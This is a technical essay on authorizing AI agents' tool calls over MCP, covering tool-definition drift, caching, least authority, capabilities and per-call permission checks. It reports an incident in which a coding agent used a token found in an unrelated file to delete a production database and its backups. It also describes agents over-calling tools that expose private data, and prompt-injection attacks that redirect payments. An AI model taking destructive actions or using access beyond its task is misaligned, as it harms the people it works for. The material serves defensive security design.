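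Clients rarely detect when a tool's definition changes during a session. Ameur and colleagues built a test server that changed its file-reading tool partway through a session, removing a restriction and adding a web address while keeping the name and description. They also read source code and documentation for products they didn't run. They could determine the behaviour of six of the eight products they studied, and none of the six asked the user to approve the changed tool. VS Code, for instance, ties an approval to an identifier derived from the tool's name. The Vercel AI SDK can flag a changed definition, but only if a developer turns that feature on.

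The usual remedy is to hash the definition, which means computing a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. The client stores the fingerprint with the approval and asks again if the two no longer match. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposed an early version in which the tool's provider also signs each definition. The drawback is the number of questions. Ameur and colleagues counted how many approvals several rules would have requested for existing tools in their 604 releases:

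| When the client asks again | Repeat approvals | Widening changes accepted silently, out of 412 |
|---|---|---|
| After any change to the definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| After any change to the input format | 1,197 | 0 |
| Unless all old calls stay valid | 617 | 412 |
| Unless the new format allows nothing new (*SchemaCaps*) | 645 | 0 |

The *SchemaCaps* rule produces only 28 more prompts than the rule that misses every widening change. But it ignores tool descriptions, which the model reads, so an attacker could put instructions in one. For tools that move money or send data outside the company, hashing the whole definition is probably worth the extra prompts. The *SchemaCaps* rule makes more sense for the rest.

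A client has to keep these fingerprints itself. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 72,606 version records in the public MCP registry and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. Among 8,900 servers with more than one version, about 41% had changed silently, but that figure includes servers that had only reworded their description. The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name are more concerning. Most had probably just changed hosting, but a client can't distinguish that from a takeover, so it should store the server's address with the approval too.

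A fingerprint of a tool's definition doesn't reveal changes in the code behind it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, sent the same call to two versions of DBHub, a database server, in read-only mode. The older version changed the database and the newer one refused, although the relevant definitions matched. Version numbers are no more reliable. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical requests to tools on 16 servers over several weeks and found that seven tools had drifted while every server's recorded version stayed the same.

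### Sending a list version with the call

Asking for a new approval protects later calls but not one that the model has already written. A `tools/call` request contains a tool name and arguments but doesn't identify the tool list that the model read. Kim and Kang give an example from GitHub's MCP server. If a call to create a repository omits the privacy setting, version 1.4.0 makes the repository private and version 1.3.0 makes it public. A model that has read the 1.4.0 definition can correctly omit the setting to create a private repository. If the operator returns to 1.3.0 before the call arrives, the repository and its code will be public. The caller may well have permission to create both kinds of repository, so the call would pass a check on the tool's name alone.

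A notification of the change doesn't solve this. Kim and Kang tested calls from an OpenAI model in Codex, the company's coding agent. While the calls were waiting for approval, they changed the test tool's default and had the server announce the change. All 12 waiting calls still went out as written and produced the new effect.

The same mismatch can occur during a gradual update, when some copies of a server run the new version and others the old. Kim and Kang reproduced it with two copies of each version behind a load balancer, and the mismatch disappeared when they kept each client on one copy. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a session in the 2025 protocol tied a client to the copy that had issued the session. Any copy can now handle any request, which makes servers easier to run but removes some accidental protection against mixed versions.

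Kim and Kang propose sending version information with each call. A gateway attaches a signed credential to each tool in the list, recording the tool's definition, the list version and the software behind it. The client returns the credential with the call, outside the arguments, and the gateway rejects the call if the credential doesn't match the software about to run it. The full system can also approve a specific replacement version in advance if that version would keep the call's effect within the original limits. In a test with six waiting calls, three of which would have created public repositories, the full system blocked those three and completed the others. Requiring the exact original version stopped all six.

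This is a research extension to MCP, and both the client and the gateway must support it. A simpler option for a builder who controls the server is to require any argument that matters, such as the privacy setting, so that the call doesn't depend on a default. In Kim and Kang's tests, calls that explicitly requested a private repository got one from both versions. Another option is to rename a tool whenever its meaning changes. A call based on the old list then fails as an unknown tool, which gives the client a reason to fetch the list again.

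### A new tool that the client cannot see

If the shop adds a tool for exchanging damaged goods at 12:02:00, a client that receives no notification won't show it until 12:05:00. In the meantime, the assistant may tell the worker it can't arrange an exchange. This only hurts usability, because a missing tool gives the agent no extra authority. A notification or a refetch fixes it.

Notifications work only if the client acts on them. According to a feature request on Cursor's forum, Cursor's command-line agent ignores them during a session, so new tools don't appear until the user restarts it. The requester wanted servers to start with one tool and add others when the agent called it, to keep the model's prompt short. The July 2026 rules no longer allow this, because the tool list would change as a side effect of another request.

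### What caching saves and what it risks

Storing lists has benefits beyond avoiding the repeated requests that Alexander described. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), which introduced the two storage fields, points out that many clients and servers struggle to support the long-lived streams that notifications need. Giving a list a lifetime lets them work without those streams. The lifetime also indicates how stable the list is, which notifications don't.

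Stable lists also make the model cheaper to run. Model providers can reuse their processing of an earlier prompt when a new one starts with the same text, and tool descriptions often sit near the start. The Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that servers return tools in the same order every time if the tools haven't changed. Tailoring the list to each user reduces this reuse, but the model makes fewer calls to tools that the user can't use.

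A misconfigured or malicious server might set a very long lifetime. McCaffrey's proposal argues that "the security risk is minimal", because the lifetime is a hint and clients can ignore it or refetch if they suspect a change. This argument is weak, since a client usually has no reason to suspect a change unless the server sends a notification.

The conclusion holds much better if the server checks current grants at every call, because the age of the list then doesn't affect whether a refund goes out. The proposal's security section doesn't mention this condition. The published rules require access controls for each tool, but *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,137 MCP servers and found that 46.4% had missing authorization or reused a stored decision. Some of these are probably harmless, such as a server that only one person can reach,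 and the study didn't measure the effect of old lists. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a server checks each call.

If a server doesn't check authority on each call, a well-behaved assistant is restrained mainly by the tool list, because it normally calls only the tools it can see. The longer the client stores an old list, the longer the assistant can keep issuing forbidden refunds. Documentation for the official Model Context Protocol PHP kit shows a public tool list with a lifetime of one hour, though caching is off by default, and the Python kit's limit would allow a full day. A shorter lifetime would reduce the damage from an honest client but wouldn't stop a client that calls the tool by name even when it isn't listed.

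Checking permissions at every call also doesn't catch a change in what a tool does, as the GitHub example shows. The check has to cover the call's exact effect, including any values the server fills in, not just the tool's name. The shop can then choose the lifetime of its tool list for convenience. Five minutes with notifications is reasonable for support workers, and an hour would be acceptable if the tools seldom change.

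## Choosing the least authority a task needs

Checking the current grants on every call doesn't help if a grant was too broad from the start, because the server will allow any call the grant covers.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026 because a coding agent had more authority than its task needed. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the database and its volume-level backups with one API call to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

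The agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched the code, and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production volumes. The company hadn't realized this, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, which cautions that some details come from the chatbot's own account. PocketOS eventually got its data back.

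Nobody had withdrawn the token, so checking it again would still have allowed the deletion. Limiting the token to domain records or to staging would have prevented the loss, as would keeping it out of files the agent could read.

### From "may issue refunds" to one refund

The shop's refund grant has the same fault, because it covers any order, amount or date. If the kettle complaint is ticket 42, the manager could replace "may issue refunds" with "one refund of at most $40 on ticket 42 within 10 minutes". The table shows what each limit adds.

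| Limit | In the shop's grant | Harm it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The refund tool only | The assistant sends money through a supplier payment tool |
| Operation | Issue a refund, but not change refund rules | One call alters what happens to later refunds |
| Object | The order attached to ticket 42 | Another customer's order gets the refund |
| Argument value | At most $40, to the original card | A typing error pays $4,000, or an attacker redirects the money |
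| Number of uses | One | A retry loop pays the customer repeatedly |
| Time | 10 minutes | Someone uses a forgotten grant that night |
| Task | This assistant's work on the kettle complaint | A different conversation or agent uses the grant |

Leaving out one limit can undo much of the benefit of the others. If an agent can refund at most $40 per call but can make any number of calls, it could get stuck in a loop and pay out $4,000 in 100 refunds. It could also pay out that much in a single call if it were limited to one refund with no cap on the amount.

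The values in the grant must also come from somewhere the customer can't edit. The refund tool takes an order number, so the server should look up ticket 42's order in the shop's own records. The $40 should come from the support worker's request or the price on the order. Neither value should come from the ticket's text, because the customer wrote it.

The time limit also caps the revocation window at ten minutes, provided every component with a copy of the grant enforces the expiry time. That still gives the worker time for a slow reply or a phone call.

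Even with the narrower grant, the shop can lose $40 by refunding a customer whose kettle isn't broken. It can lose more if the assistant has another way to move money, such as changing a ticket's status to trigger the automatic payout described earlier. A builder therefore has to narrow the permission to edit tickets as well.

### Least permission and least authority

The automatic payout gives the assistant authority that its recorded permissions don't show. Miller and Shapiro, who distinguished permission from authority, thought it unclear which of the two Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege meant to minimize, and considered the difference enormous. For an agent, minimizing authority is the safer goal. PocketOS may never have decided to let its coding agent delete volumes, but it gave the agent that authority by letting it read the file that contained the token.

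Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands for copying a file to show how a program's design affects the authority it needs. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the `cp` program receives two file names and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files and passes the open connections to `cat`. The `cat` program needs access to nothing else, although ordinary Unix systems still give it all the user's permissions.

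The shop's refund tool works like `cp` because it takes an order number and uses a credential that works for every order. To make it more like `cat`, the shop could put a "let the assistant refund this" button on the page for ticket 42. Pressing it would select the order and create a grant for that order alone. The worker has to identify the order anyway, so the narrower grant wouldn't require an extra question.

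### Access lists and capabilities

An access list is kept with a resource and names the people or programs that may use it. A capability, the unforgeable reference that Hardy proposed for the confused compiler, is held by the program that uses it. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource, an access list is a column and a program's set of capabilities is a row. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that such a table can mislead readers into treating the two as equivalent, because it shows current permissions but not how they can change.

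With access lists, a program names a resource separately from proving that it may use it, as Hardy's compiler did, while a capability does both at once. An access list also needs a stable name for each entry. Programs start and stop too often for listing each one to be practical, so access lists usually name user accounts, and every program a user runs gets the same access. This suits agents poorly, because an agent that starts 20 helpers for a few minutes would have to register each one or let them all share its account. With capabilities, it could give each helper only the references needed for its part of the work.

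Capabilities also let someone delegate access and later withdraw it. In an example from Miller and colleagues, Alice gives Bob access to Carol through a forwarder, an object that passes Bob's messages on to Carol. Bob can share the forwarder with Ted, but he can't give Ted direct access to Carol because he doesn't have it himself. When Alice switches off the forwarder, Bob and Ted both lose access. Alice can also narrow the access by using a forwarder that passes on only some messages, such as requests to read.

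The same rule can apply to grants between agents. If G₀ is the set of effects in the original grant and R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ are the restrictions added at each step, the last agent in the chain has

Gₖ = G₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₖ.

Passing authority from one agent to another can't expand the set of allowed actions. For example, suppose the manager lets the assistant refund up to $200 on the worker's tickets, and the assistant lets a helper refund up to $40 on ticket 42. If the helper then grants another agent $60, that agent can still refund only $40.

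A limit on the number of uses has to be handled separately, because it depends on how many times the grant has already been used. If the assistant gives a one-refund grant to two helpers, the server has to keep a single count for both, or the shop could pay the refund twice.

The formula also covers only one chain of delegation. An agent that holds several grants can use all of them together, along with any key it finds in a file. Even without such a key, the combination can be harmful. For example, an agent with one grant to read salary records and another to send email could send the salaries outside the company. Surapani and colleagues name limiting such combinations as one of the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

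### Why agents make least authority difficult

An administrator can often work out what authority a conventional program needs by reading its code or documentation, but an agent chooses its tools as it works. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reply to an email and attach a file from a cloud drive. The agent may have to search the drive and open several files before attaching the right one. A plan made at the start could easily omit one of those steps.

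Outside text can also change what the agent does. It might hide an instruction to use an unrelated tool, which a list of allowed tools would block. But an attacker can instead change an argument to the right tool. If a user asks an agent to pay a $100 bill, the agent might use the payment tool and enter the correct amount but send the money to the attacker's account. Some tasks require following instructions in outside text, such as entering a verification code that a website has emailed, so the agent can't ignore all such instructions.

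Agents also go beyond what was requested when nobody is attacking them. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in eight areas where tools expose private data, including banking and healthcare. Each area had six tools. An agent asked to check a balance needs only the balance tool, but it may also retrieve the transaction history and card details. Two people labelled the smallest set of tools needed for each of 240 original requests, interpreting the wording strictly, and the researchers paraphrased these requests to make the full 720. The researchers divided the number of tools the agent called by the number it needed.

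All seven models averaged more than 1, ranging from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3's low score may not show restraint, since it also missed more of the tools it needed than any other model did. The wording of the request mattered most. Models called almost exactly the right tools for precise requests, but about 2.7 times as many as necessary for vague ones. Changing the randomness of the models' output made no significant difference.

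Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple cost model. Let c⁻ be the cost of leaving out a tool that the task needs and c⁺ the cost of calling one that it doesn't. An agent that minimizes its expected cost should call a tool whenever the probability that the task needs it is above

τ = c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺).

If leaving out a needed tool is four times as bad as making an unnecessary call, τ is 0.2, so the agent should call any tool with more than a 20% chance of being needed. The researchers offer this as an interpretation and don't claim that models do this calculation. But it suggests why an agent trained to be helpful might retrieve too much, particularly when none of the harm to privacy falls on the agent.

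Reading requests strictly exaggerates the problem somewhat. When people judged 340 of the extra calls, they found 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. The seven models come from only four families (Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi), so the results may not carry over to models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### Instructions to the model are a weak limit

Zhang and colleagues also tried five remedies in the prompt. Listing exactly the tools that the request required was the only one that clearly reduced the extra calls without losing needed ones. It lowered the average ratio to 0.96, and the agents still called 95% of the needed tools. Telling agents to restate the user's intent left the ratio at 1.74, about the same as with no remedy. Having them ask for clarification lowered the ratio to 1.09, but they called only 74% of the needed tools. That figure understates performance in real use,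 because the test counted a question as a failure to act and never answered it.

Someone can write an exact list only if they already know which tools the task needs. When the researchers added spare tools to the list, the models made extra calls roughly in proportion to the number of tools added. Granting a few more tools in case they prove useful therefore has a downside even without an attacker.

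The researchers then tested a method called SelfAudit, in which the agent justifies each planned call from the user's words and removes the calls it can't justify. On moderate and vague requests, it reduced the ratio from 2.28 to 1.68 and the amount of private data in unnecessary calls by 43%. But the agents also called fewer of the tools they needed, 89% instead of 94%. Nearly all the improvement came from the removal step. Asking for justifications alone made the agents call more tools, apparently because they used the reasons they gave as an excuse to make the calls.

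SelfAudit may help reduce mistakes, but it leaves the decision with the model. The shop's refund limit should be in the grant, and the server should enforce it.

### Writing the plan before reading untrusted text

ToolFence derives narrow permissions from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material. A separate language model receives only the request and descriptions of the tools the operator has approved. It writes a plan listing the allowed tools, the effect of each, the permitted source of each important argument, and usually the number of uses allowed. A conventional program then checks every proposed call against this plan.

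Each argument must match a value in the user's request or a trusted record, must come from a particular field of a particular tool's output, or is left to the agent to choose. In the shop, the $40 would have to match the worker's request, and the order number would have to come from the order field of ticket 42. If the customer's message asked for a refund on a different order and the agent tried to issue it, the program would refuse the call.

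When the agent proposes a call that isn't in the plan, another isolated model can review it and add a limited permission. The agent must then propose the call again, and the program checks it as before. Tool output can supply a value that the plan calls for, but it can't add a permission by itself.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo, a set of office and banking tasks with planted instructions. With the model Qwen3-max, attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time without a defence and never with ToolFence. The agent's success rate on tasks without attacks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On a subset of tasks, the agent took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as without it.

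The checks on arguments did much of the work. In a separate test with Llama 3.3 70B, removing them raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. The researchers also measured what different limits add, using 285 unauthorized proposals and 227 legitimate ones:

| Limits in force | Unauthorized proposals allowed, out of 285 |
|---|---|
| Tool only | 254 |
| Tool and source of arguments | 231 |
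| The above and the stage of the task | 118 |
| The above and the number of uses | 5 |

The system allowed all 227 legitimate proposals at every level. The researchers deliberately added proposals that came at the wrong stage or reused a spent grant, so the size of each step isn't a guide to real attacks. But the table does show that naming the right tool still allows many kinds of misuse. The five remaining failures came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord", and checking where a value came from can't detect that the user was deceived.

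ToolFence did worse against long attacks that spread instructions over several records. On AgentLAB, a test of such attacks, it lowered the attack success rate with Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%. An attacker can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the work, and the reviewing model may then approve it.

### Giving people narrower choices

A system can also ask the user to set the limits. Most clients offer "allow once" and "always allow" for a whole tool, so approving a file search in one project can permit searches of the entire computer. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program between the client and its MCP servers that offers choices such as "this file" or "this folder".

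ConLeash describes each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. It arranges the possible values from narrow to broad. An approval covers a new call only if the call is at least as narrow in all four respects:

(lᵢ, lₒ, τ, E) ⊑ (lᵢ′, lₒ′, τ′, E′) if and only if lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′, lₒ ⊑ lₒ′, τ ⊑ τ′ and E ⊑ E′.

Here lᵢ and lₒ are the source and destination, τ is the sensitivity (not the threshold in the earlier formula), and E is the set of effects. For example, an approval to read any file in a folder covers reading one of those files, but not deleting it. The system also compares the actual paths, so permission for one project folder doesn't extend to another. It keeps sensitive data marked as sensitive after the agent compresses or copies it. Users can add firm rules in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending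 certain files outside the company.

The researchers replayed 1,435 tool calls from 50 work sessions by six developers. By their count, 291 calls went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278, and "always allow" caught none. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model assesses the risk of each call, caught six. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers counted violations using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. Auto mode looks for dangerous actions and wasn't designed to track earlier approvals.

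ConLeash's rules can't express "for the next 10 minutes", which is an important limit for the shop. ConLeash also keeps its approvals on the client side, so the server still needs its own narrow grant for refunds.

### Too many questions, blocked work and wrong rules

Narrow grants can produce too many prompts, and people may stop reading them. In the ConLeash user study, only three of the 16 people said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "always allow" just to get rid of them. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2004) recognized this problem in *The Structure of Authority* and argued that least authority has to include enough authority to do the job, at the right time.

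Offering people better approval choices can reduce how often they are asked. In the same study, ConLeash used earlier approvals to allow 41.9% of calls without asking again. With ConLeash, participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% under the ordinary tool-level dialog, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. But the study was small and short, so it doesn't show whether people would still read the choices after months of use. Creating the grant from something the worker already does, as with the refund button, removes the need to ask.

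Blocking legitimate work is a more serious problem. When ToolFence could not add permissions during a task, attacks succeeded slightly less often (4.8% instead of 5.1%), but the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks under attack. It completed 44.3% with the full system and 40.1% with no defence. A fixed plan can therefore disrupt useful work more than the attacks do. The agent needs a way to request more authority, and someone or something else has to decide whether to grant it.

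Using a language model to write or interpret the rules introduces errors. ConLeash tests each new rule against examples written by a separate model call. It correctly enforced 45 of the 48 rules that participants wrote, and the other three were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". On a larger set of constructed cases, it stopped every violation in only 86.4% of the rule-breaking sequences that used one server and 73.9% of those that used several. Some rules needed distinctions that the system couldn't express, such as which email addresses belong to outsiders.

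Speed is a problem too. Li and colleagues report that checking the policy takes 8.2 milliseconds, but the model takes another 4.69 seconds to classify each call. They suggest doing some of this work in advance.

A company can limit these errors by letting the model fill in as little as possible. ToolFence takes the type and effect of each tool from a list that the operator has reviewed, so the planning model can't relabel a payment as a harmless read. The shop could go further and write its refund rule by hand, with blanks for the ticket and the amount. The server would fill them in from the ticket record and the worker's request. Rules written by a model make more sense for varied tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse.

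### A grant for the whole task

Narrow permissions for single calls can become hard to manage when a task involves several servers. *Least-Privilege MCP Tool Calls Need a Mission* (2026) describes an agent preparing financial papers for a company's board. The agent reads figures from one server, creates a document on another and notifies a reviewer through a third. Each server has its own authorization server and may require separate approval. The user then sees three requests, each for part of a task they thought they had already approved, and an auditor later has to match three sets of records by time and user name.

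The article proposes a shared record called a Mission. The user approves a description of the task, including its goal, what it concerns, its constraints and when it ends. The authorization system derives narrow permissions from this record. For the board papers, these would allow reading the third-quarter figures for one company, creating a confidential document from one template, and notifying the audit committee. Each token or decision refers to the Mission, and each server still applies its own rules.

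If the agent needs figures from another quarter, it has to request an expansion. The person deciding can see the original task instead of an isolated request to read financial data. If they approve the expansion, the system creates a new Mission linked to the old one. Calls within the original limits don't need the task to be approved again, although a server may still require confirmation before a sensitive step.

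Permissions tied to a task record can expire when the task ends, whereas the scopes that MCP clients accumulate can remain long after the work that needed them. The record is also a sensible place to limit the total effect of the agent's actions. For instance, the shop could set a single $40 limit for ticket 42 that covers refunds, store credit and replacement goods together, since a separate $40 limit on each would allow $120.

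The argument for a shared record is convincing when tasks cross several systems. But the Mission is still a proposal, and it works only if the authorization systems involved support it. The shop has one server, so it could get most of the benefit by storing a task number with each grant. It would also need to update the task when the worker changes the request.

A poorly defined Mission could increase the risk by putting too much authority under one approval. The article warns against one bundle of permissions that lets an agent read private data, take in untrusted text and send information outside. Someone who approves "prepare the board papers" may not realize that this includes emailing them to anyone. The record should therefore describe the whole task, but each permission under it should stay as narrow as permission to issue the refund on ticket 42.

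## Deciding each call from current permissions

A grant for one $40 refund on ticket 42 protects the shop only if some component checks each refund call against that grant. The check needs facts from the token, the ticket records, the permission records and the company's general rules. The order also matters, because the component has to identify the agent before it can look up the right current grants.

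### The procedure

The server runs these steps every time a tool call arrives:

```
on_tool_call(request):
    token = verify(request.token)           # signature, issuer, expiry
    if token is invalid:                    record it; return 401
    if this_server not in token.audience:   record it; return 401

    user   = token.user
    agent  = token.agent
    task   = find_task(request.task_id, user, agent)
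    effect = resolve(request.tool, request.arguments, task)
    facts  = read_current_grants_and_policy(user, agent, task, effect)

    if user, agent, task, effect or facts is missing:
        decision = REFUSE
    else if facts.user_may(effect)
        and facts.delegated(agent, task, effect)
        and token.covers(effect)
        and facts.policy_permits(effect):
        decision = ALLOW
    else:
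        decision = REFUSE

    record(time, user, agent, task, effect, facts, decision)
    if decision is ALLOW: return perform(effect)
    return refusal
```

The audience check prevents a server from reusing a client's token at another server. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes how a malicious server could replay a token it received from a client at any server that trusts the same issuer but skips this check. An MCP client names the intended server when it requests a token, and the authorization server ties the token to that name. This prevents replay only if the receiving server checks the name.

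The identities of both the user and the agent should come from the verified token. MCP requests also carry the client's name and version, but the client supplies these, so an attacker can copy them. OAuth has a standard field, `act`, for the party acting on a user's behalf. McGuinness recommends using it to keep the user and the agent distinct in both the authorization decision and the log.

If the token identifies only the agent, the server can't tell which employee asked for the work. In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, Stevens (2026) plans a company assistant with four servers that handle identity differently. The document server receives a token for the employee, so a search returns only what that employee may read. Database queries run under the agent's identity, because the tasks read a fixed set of tables. The agent has no token for email. It proposes a message, and once someone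 approves it, the company's backend sends it under the approver's authority. Refunds in the shop depend on which worker is asking, so the shop server must be able to identify both the worker and the agent.

The `resolve` step turns "refund ticket 42" into a $40 refund on order 1187 to the original card. It uses the shop's records and fills in any value the client left out. The server then issues this resolved refund. If it went back to the raw arguments, it could issue a different refund from the one it checked.

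If the ticket has no order, or the server gets no response from the permission records, it refuses the call. It records refusals as well as approvals, since a run of refused calls may be the first sign of a stale copy or an attack. The server should also record decisions separately from outcomes. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* for its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit warns that the toolkit's log shows what an agent attempted and whether the rules allowed it, but not whether the action worked. An "allowed" entry therefore doesn't prove that the customer got $40.

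Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, a server can respond to a call by asking for more input, such as a confirmation from the user. The client then retries the original call with that input attached. The retry is an independent request, so the server should run the whole procedure again. Otherwise a worker could open the confirmation at 12:00:50, click "yes" at 12:01:05 and get a refund that the manager had forbidden in between.

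### Four sets that must all contain the call

The condition in the middle of the pseudocode can be written as an intersection. At time t, the allowed authority is

A(t) = U(t) ∩ D(t) ∩ K ∩ P(t),

where each letter stands for a set of exact effects:

- U(t) is what the user may do.
- D(t) is what someone entitled to do so has delegated to the agent for this task.
- K is what the token covers.
- P(t) is what the company's general policy permits.

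U, D and P depend on the time because the server reads them from current records. K has no t because the scopes in a self-contained token stay the same until it expires.

For the $40 refund on order 1187, suppose that the manager withdrew refunds from the assistant only, so the support worker can still issue them by hand:

| Set | Contains the refund at 12:00:55? | Contains it at 12:01:05? |
|---|---|---|
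| U, the worker's own permissions | Yes | Yes |
| D, delegated to the assistant | Yes | No |
| K, covered by the token | Yes | Yes |
| P, general policy | Yes | Yes |
| A, allowed | Yes | No |

The client's tool list and settings don't appear in A. If L is the set of effects that they let through, the agent can cause at most

F(t) = A(t) ∩ L,

and F(t) is always a subset of A(t). Adding a tool to the list or ticking "always allow" enlarges L, but a larger L can't add anything to A. The token also reaches the server through the client, and it too can only take effects away. These are the same limits as in the simpler rule G ∩ C, with G split into the user's permissions, the delegation and the policy.

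All four tests must apply to the same exact effect. Suppose the server checks only whether the worker may use the refund tool and whether the assistant may handle ticket 42. Both checks could pass for a $4,000 refund on ticket 42, even though neither the worker nor the assistant may issue one. The server should run each test on the full refund, including its amount and order.

Scheduled jobs run with no user present, so the builder has to decide whose permissions to use. If the builder treats a missing user as no restriction, a nightly refund job will have more authority than any support worker. It is safer to give each job a named owner and use that person's current permissions, so that the job stops when the owner leaves the company. The company then has to assign the job to someone else, which may be annoying but makes a person responsible for it.

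### The kettle refund at 12:01:05

The manager withdraws the assistant's refund permission at 12:01:00, and the call arrives five seconds later with a token issued at 12:00:00. Whether the server allows the call depends on where it gets its information about the assistant's permissions.

| Design | What the server uses | Outcome | Worst-case delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token only | The refund scope from 12:00:00 | Pays $40 | 60 minutes, the token's lifetime |
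| Policy cached for 30 seconds | An "allowed" answer from 12:00:50 | Pays $40, and would refuse from 12:01:20 | 30 seconds |
| Policy read directly | The grant record at 12:01:05 | Refuses | Close to zero, plus any delay in copying the record |

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists the first design as a common mistake, describing it as treating the scopes in a token as sufficient without authorization logic on the server.

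The second design could also have refused the refund. If the server had last read the policy at 12:00:30, its answer would have expired at 12:01:00 and the next read would have found the withdrawal. On a busy server that refreshes the answer as soon as it expires, the answer at a random moment is equally likely to be any age from 0 to 30 seconds. A call five seconds after the withdrawal would therefore use an answer from before the withdrawal about 83% of the time (25/30). On a quiet server with no recent answer to reuse, the refund would fail.

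The delay can be longer than a cache's stated lifetime. Auth0 FGA's *Consistency Modes*, the documentation of a hosted permission service, describes two layers of cache that each last 10 seconds. These lifetimes add up, as they did for the token's window, so a deleted permission can keep appearing for up to 20 seconds.

Skipping the cache doesn't always give the latest answer either. Auth0 FGA copies its records between regions, so a server in one region may still use a permission that a manager has just withdrawn in another. Auth0 calls this lag negligible for companies whose servers are all in one region, but a company with refund servers on two continents should measure it and add it to the revocation window.

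OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, leaves caching off by default. With caching on, each query can either accept a cached answer or go to the database, and OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes* warns that always going to the database significantly affects performance. It suggests storing the time when a record last changed and skipping the cache only after a recent change. This is sensible, but the sample code on that page does the opposite. It uses the cache when the change is recent and skips it when the change is old, so a builder who copies the code would get stale answers right after a change.

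The easiest policy for the shop is to read permissions directly from the database for refunds and accept cached answers for reading tickets. Refunds are rare enough that the extra queries shouldn't matter.

### Where to put the check

Four components between the agent and the money could refuse the call, but an attacker or a careless program can bypass each one in a different way.

| Enforcement point | What it can use | Bypass it leaves open |
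|---|---|---|
| Client | The conversation, the user's settings | Any other program that calls the server |
| Gateway | The token, the tool's name, perhaps the arguments | Any network route that reaches the server directly |
| Server | The exact arguments and the shop's own records | Any other program with a key to the payment system |
| Payment system | Every refund, whoever sends it | Any way of giving money that doesn't use this payment system, such as store credit |

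#### The client

The bypass in the first row is easy to overlook because the client's limits can work perfectly. *Copilot Studio* (Gomez, 2026) gives an example from a conference demonstration built with Microsoft's agent-making tool of the same name. Three specialist agents for sales, finance and inventory shared one custom MCP server with eight tools. The sales agent could use four of them and the other agents two each, with no overlap. Copilot Studio enforced these limits in its orchestrator, the program that runs the agents, so the finance agent couldn't look up inventory even if it received hidden instructions to do so.

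Gomez then looked for the matching check in the server's source code and found none. The server required no key, token or identity and answered any request that reached it. The connector's settings listed no authentication either, so Copilot Studio had no credential to send. The setup notes included instructions to open an anonymous tunnel to the server, and while it was open, anyone with its address could call all eight tools.

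Gomez accepts the blame for this, having "read a tool list as an access control", and doesn't call it a defect in Copilot Studio, which worked as documented. Gomez reports no attack on the demonstration, but a real company could easily repeat the same arrangement, because every test that goes through the agents would pass. Gomez suggests asking who enforces a limit "when the caller is not the agent", since nobody did in the demonstration.

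Limits in the client are still worth having. They are much more reliable than instructions in the prompt. Microsoft tested such instructions against 60 prompts, 45 of them hostile, and found a policy violation rate of 26.67%. Client limits also stop a bad call early, when the client can still ask the user what they meant.

#### A gateway

A company can put one gateway in front of many servers, including ones it can't change. The July 2026 revision of MCP makes this easier by requiring the method and the tool's name in the HTTP headers, so a gateway can refuse refund calls without reading the request body.

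The headers alone don't describe a call's exact effect, though. A gateway that reads only the tool's name can block all refunds but can't distinguish a $40 refund from a $4,000 one. A server's developer can mark an argument for copying into a header, but only if it is text, a whole number or a true-or-false value. The shop would therefore have to express the amount in cents or as text. The headers are also a bad place for private information, because intermediaries on the network can see them.

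The gateway also relies on the server to reject requests whose header and body name different tools. Otherwise, a dishonest caller could get a refund call past the gateway by naming the ticket-reading tool in the header and the refund tool in the body. The Agentic AI Foundation says servers reject such mismatches under the new revision, but the builder should confirm that its server does. The company must also close every other route to the server, for example by configuring the server to accept connections only from the gateway.

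Even a gateway that reads the whole request may lack the facts to judge it. It receives the ticket number, 42, but only the shop's records connect that ticket with order 1187 and a $40 kettle. The gateway would need access to those records, or the server would have to make the final decision.

#### The server and the payment system

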